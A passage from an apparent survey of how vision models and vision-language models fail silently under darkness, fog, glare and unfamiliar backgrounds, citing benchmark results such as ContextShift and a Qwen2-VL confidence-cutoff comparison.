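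*Seeing without Looking* (2026) found a similar bias in answers to questions about whether an object is present. When black areas hid much of the image, LLaVA, an open vision-language model, missed 39% of the objects, up from 8%, while its false alarms rose only from 4% to 5%. With no image, it answered "no" every time. It never answered "unknown", while another model, Gemma 3, gave that answer for 9% of the partly black images.

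Larger commercial models don't all behave alike either. In the *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), some models, including Google's Gemini 2.0, often declined to answer when their inputs were fully corrupted, while others almost never did. When asked to reason step by step, Gemini 2.0 became more accurate on clean inputs, rising from 90% to 96%, but it declined to answer on 51% of fully corrupted ones, down from 81%.

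Whether the output conceals an error therefore depends heavily on which answers the task allows. A standard detector's output format provides no way to report that part of an image is unreadable. A designer could add such an answer, but the model would also have to output it at the right times.

### More data and larger models

One objection is that these failures come from gaps in the training data and have little to do with learned vision itself. Many of the failing models were trained on few dark or hazy images. Billions of internet photographs include plenty of both, so dusk is hardly a shift for a model trained on them. If this is right, silent failure should become rarer as training sets grow larger and more varied.

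Good evidence supports this view. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) finds vision-language models fairly robust to many common corruptions and suggests that their training data already contain such effects. The same explanation fits the small loss from darkening in VLM-RobustBench, the better calibration of fine-tuned foundation models, and the partial recovery of the drone detectors after further training on darkened images.

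The strongest evidence comes from Ferdous's comparison of the 2-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL, both compressed to 4 bits per weight to save memory. Ferdous set a confidence cutoff at which each model answered on 90% of the clean images, then applied it unchanged to dark and glaring ones.

| Model | Images | Share answered | Correct among the answered | Wrong answers, share of all images |
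|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | Clean | 90% | 98% | 2% |
| | Strongest darkening | 48% | 88% | 6% |
| | Strongest glare | 65% | 82% | 12% |
| 7 billion parameters | Clean | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| | Strongest darkening | 39% | 100% | 0% |
| | Strongest glare | 44% | 100% | 0% |

The larger model is a counterexample to the claim that confidence doesn't fall enough. In the dark, it declined to answer on 61 of 100 images and got the other 39 right. Its accuracy without a cutoff was 80%, so it declined about 41 images that it would have answered correctly. With only 39 answers, its true error rate could still be as high as about 7%.

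The signal was the model's internal probability for the words of its answer, which a user normally doesn't see. Its stated confidence hardly distinguished right from wrong answers in any of the low-light tests. Ferdous also found that compressing the small model lowered its accuracy by only 1.6 points but made its internal confidence a much poorer guide to errors. This matters for drones and other devices with little memory.

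Size alone doesn't guarantee robustness, though. Saxena and colleagues counted how often a corruption lowered a model's accuracy by more than a tenth. This happened in 3.8% of cases for both the 4-billion and the 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, although the larger one made fewer errors overall.

Some benchmarks may also make models look more robust than they are, because they stop before the hardest conditions. Fauzan and Surya found that the five levels of fog in ImageNet-C correspond to a visibility of about 55 to 110 metres. None of their models lost more than 5 points in that range, but all of them lost half of their advantage over guessing when visibility fell to 12 to 16 metres.

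More training data can reduce the mismatch between training and test images, but it can't restore information an image has lost, so even a better-trained model has to decline to answer at some point. The studies of size and fog used open models with at most 30 billion parameters, so they don't show how well the strongest commercial models of late 2026 do this.

### Missed objects on unfamiliar backgrounds

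A light meter is not enough to guard against silent misses, because changing the background also makes detectors miss objects. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) showed this in *ContextShift* by replacing the background of single-object COCO photographs with a different scene and running five detectors with a threshold of 0.25.

| Detector | Missed objects | False boxes | All reported boxes |
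|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | +90% | −61% | −44% |
| D-FINE | +152% | −33% | −31% |
| Faster R-CNN | +227% | −42% | −35% |
| RF-DETR | +184% | −53% | −43% |
| YOLO26 | +159% | −48% | −36% |

These changes are relative, so if YOLO26 had missed 10 of 100 objects before, it would miss about 26 afterwards. The drop in false boxes is less informative because Zlotnikov and colleagues chose backgrounds without detectable objects, so the detectors had less to mistake for an object.

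To measure how well an object fits a scene, they used a score based on how often the two occur together:

NPMI = log[P(o, s) / (P(o) · P(s))] / (−log P(o, s))

where P(o) and P(s) are the shares of images that contain the object and show the scene, and P(o, s) is the share with both. The score is 0 if the two occur together only by chance and 1 if they always do. Pizza scores 0.87 with a pizzeria and −0.18 with a Zen garden.

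In the least fitting scenes, the share of objects with any candidate box in roughly the right place fell by 22.5%, while the scores of the remaining candidates fell by only 3.3%. The loss therefore came mainly from missing candidates rather than low scores, and lowering the threshold recovered only part of it. The darkest drone images showed a similar pattern, with both recall and mAP near zero.

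The detectors did best when the scene fit the object about as well as expected by chance, and somewhat worse when it fit very well. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that a pasted object can differ from what a detector has learned about a familiar scene, in details such as lighting or size. Unaltered photographs showed the same pattern more weakly. Compared with the middle fifth, the detectors missed 29–66% more objects in the least fitting fifth and 8–23% more in the best fitting fifth. This shows that pasting isn't the whole explanation, but objects in unusual places may also be harder to detect because they are smaller or partly hidden.

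Training on altered images helped here too. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained a YOLO detector with about 11,000 extra images in which they had changed the background or moved, turned or resized an object. The retrained detector missed 9–21% fewer objects in unaltered photographs, depending on the type of alteration used in training. But it also output 22–36% more boxes, and its average precision rose by only 1–3%, so part of the drop in misses may come from the extra boxes.

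### What is special about light and contrast

The survey by Deshmukh and colleagues classifies changes in lighting as covariate shift, in which the images change but the relation between an image and its correct label stays the same. For example, the correct label for a person is still "person" at dusk. The survey treats other causes separately, including new classes and changes in objects' surroundings.

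Light is also unusually easy to measure, and linear normalisation can reverse some changes in it. An unfamiliar background has no comparable measurement or correction. The score used in ContextShift requires already knowing which object is in the picture, which is what the detector has to identify.

Preprocessing can do even less about a new kind of object, because the correct answer may not be among the model's classes. In the medical study of confidence scores, unfamiliar types of skin lesion did far more harm than corrupted images did. Correlations, such as one between a hospital and a diagnosis, can also mislead a model, even when the images look normal.

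Changed backgrounds cause a loss of detections similar to that caused by changed lighting, so lighting is a good model of how detections can disappear. However, it is a poor guide to how easily other failures can be fixed. A contrast correction that restores detections at dusk is no evidence that the detector will cope with an unusual scene.

Even a change in lighting stops resembling covariate shift once noise or rounding has erased a person from the image, because the pixels then no longer determine the correct answer.
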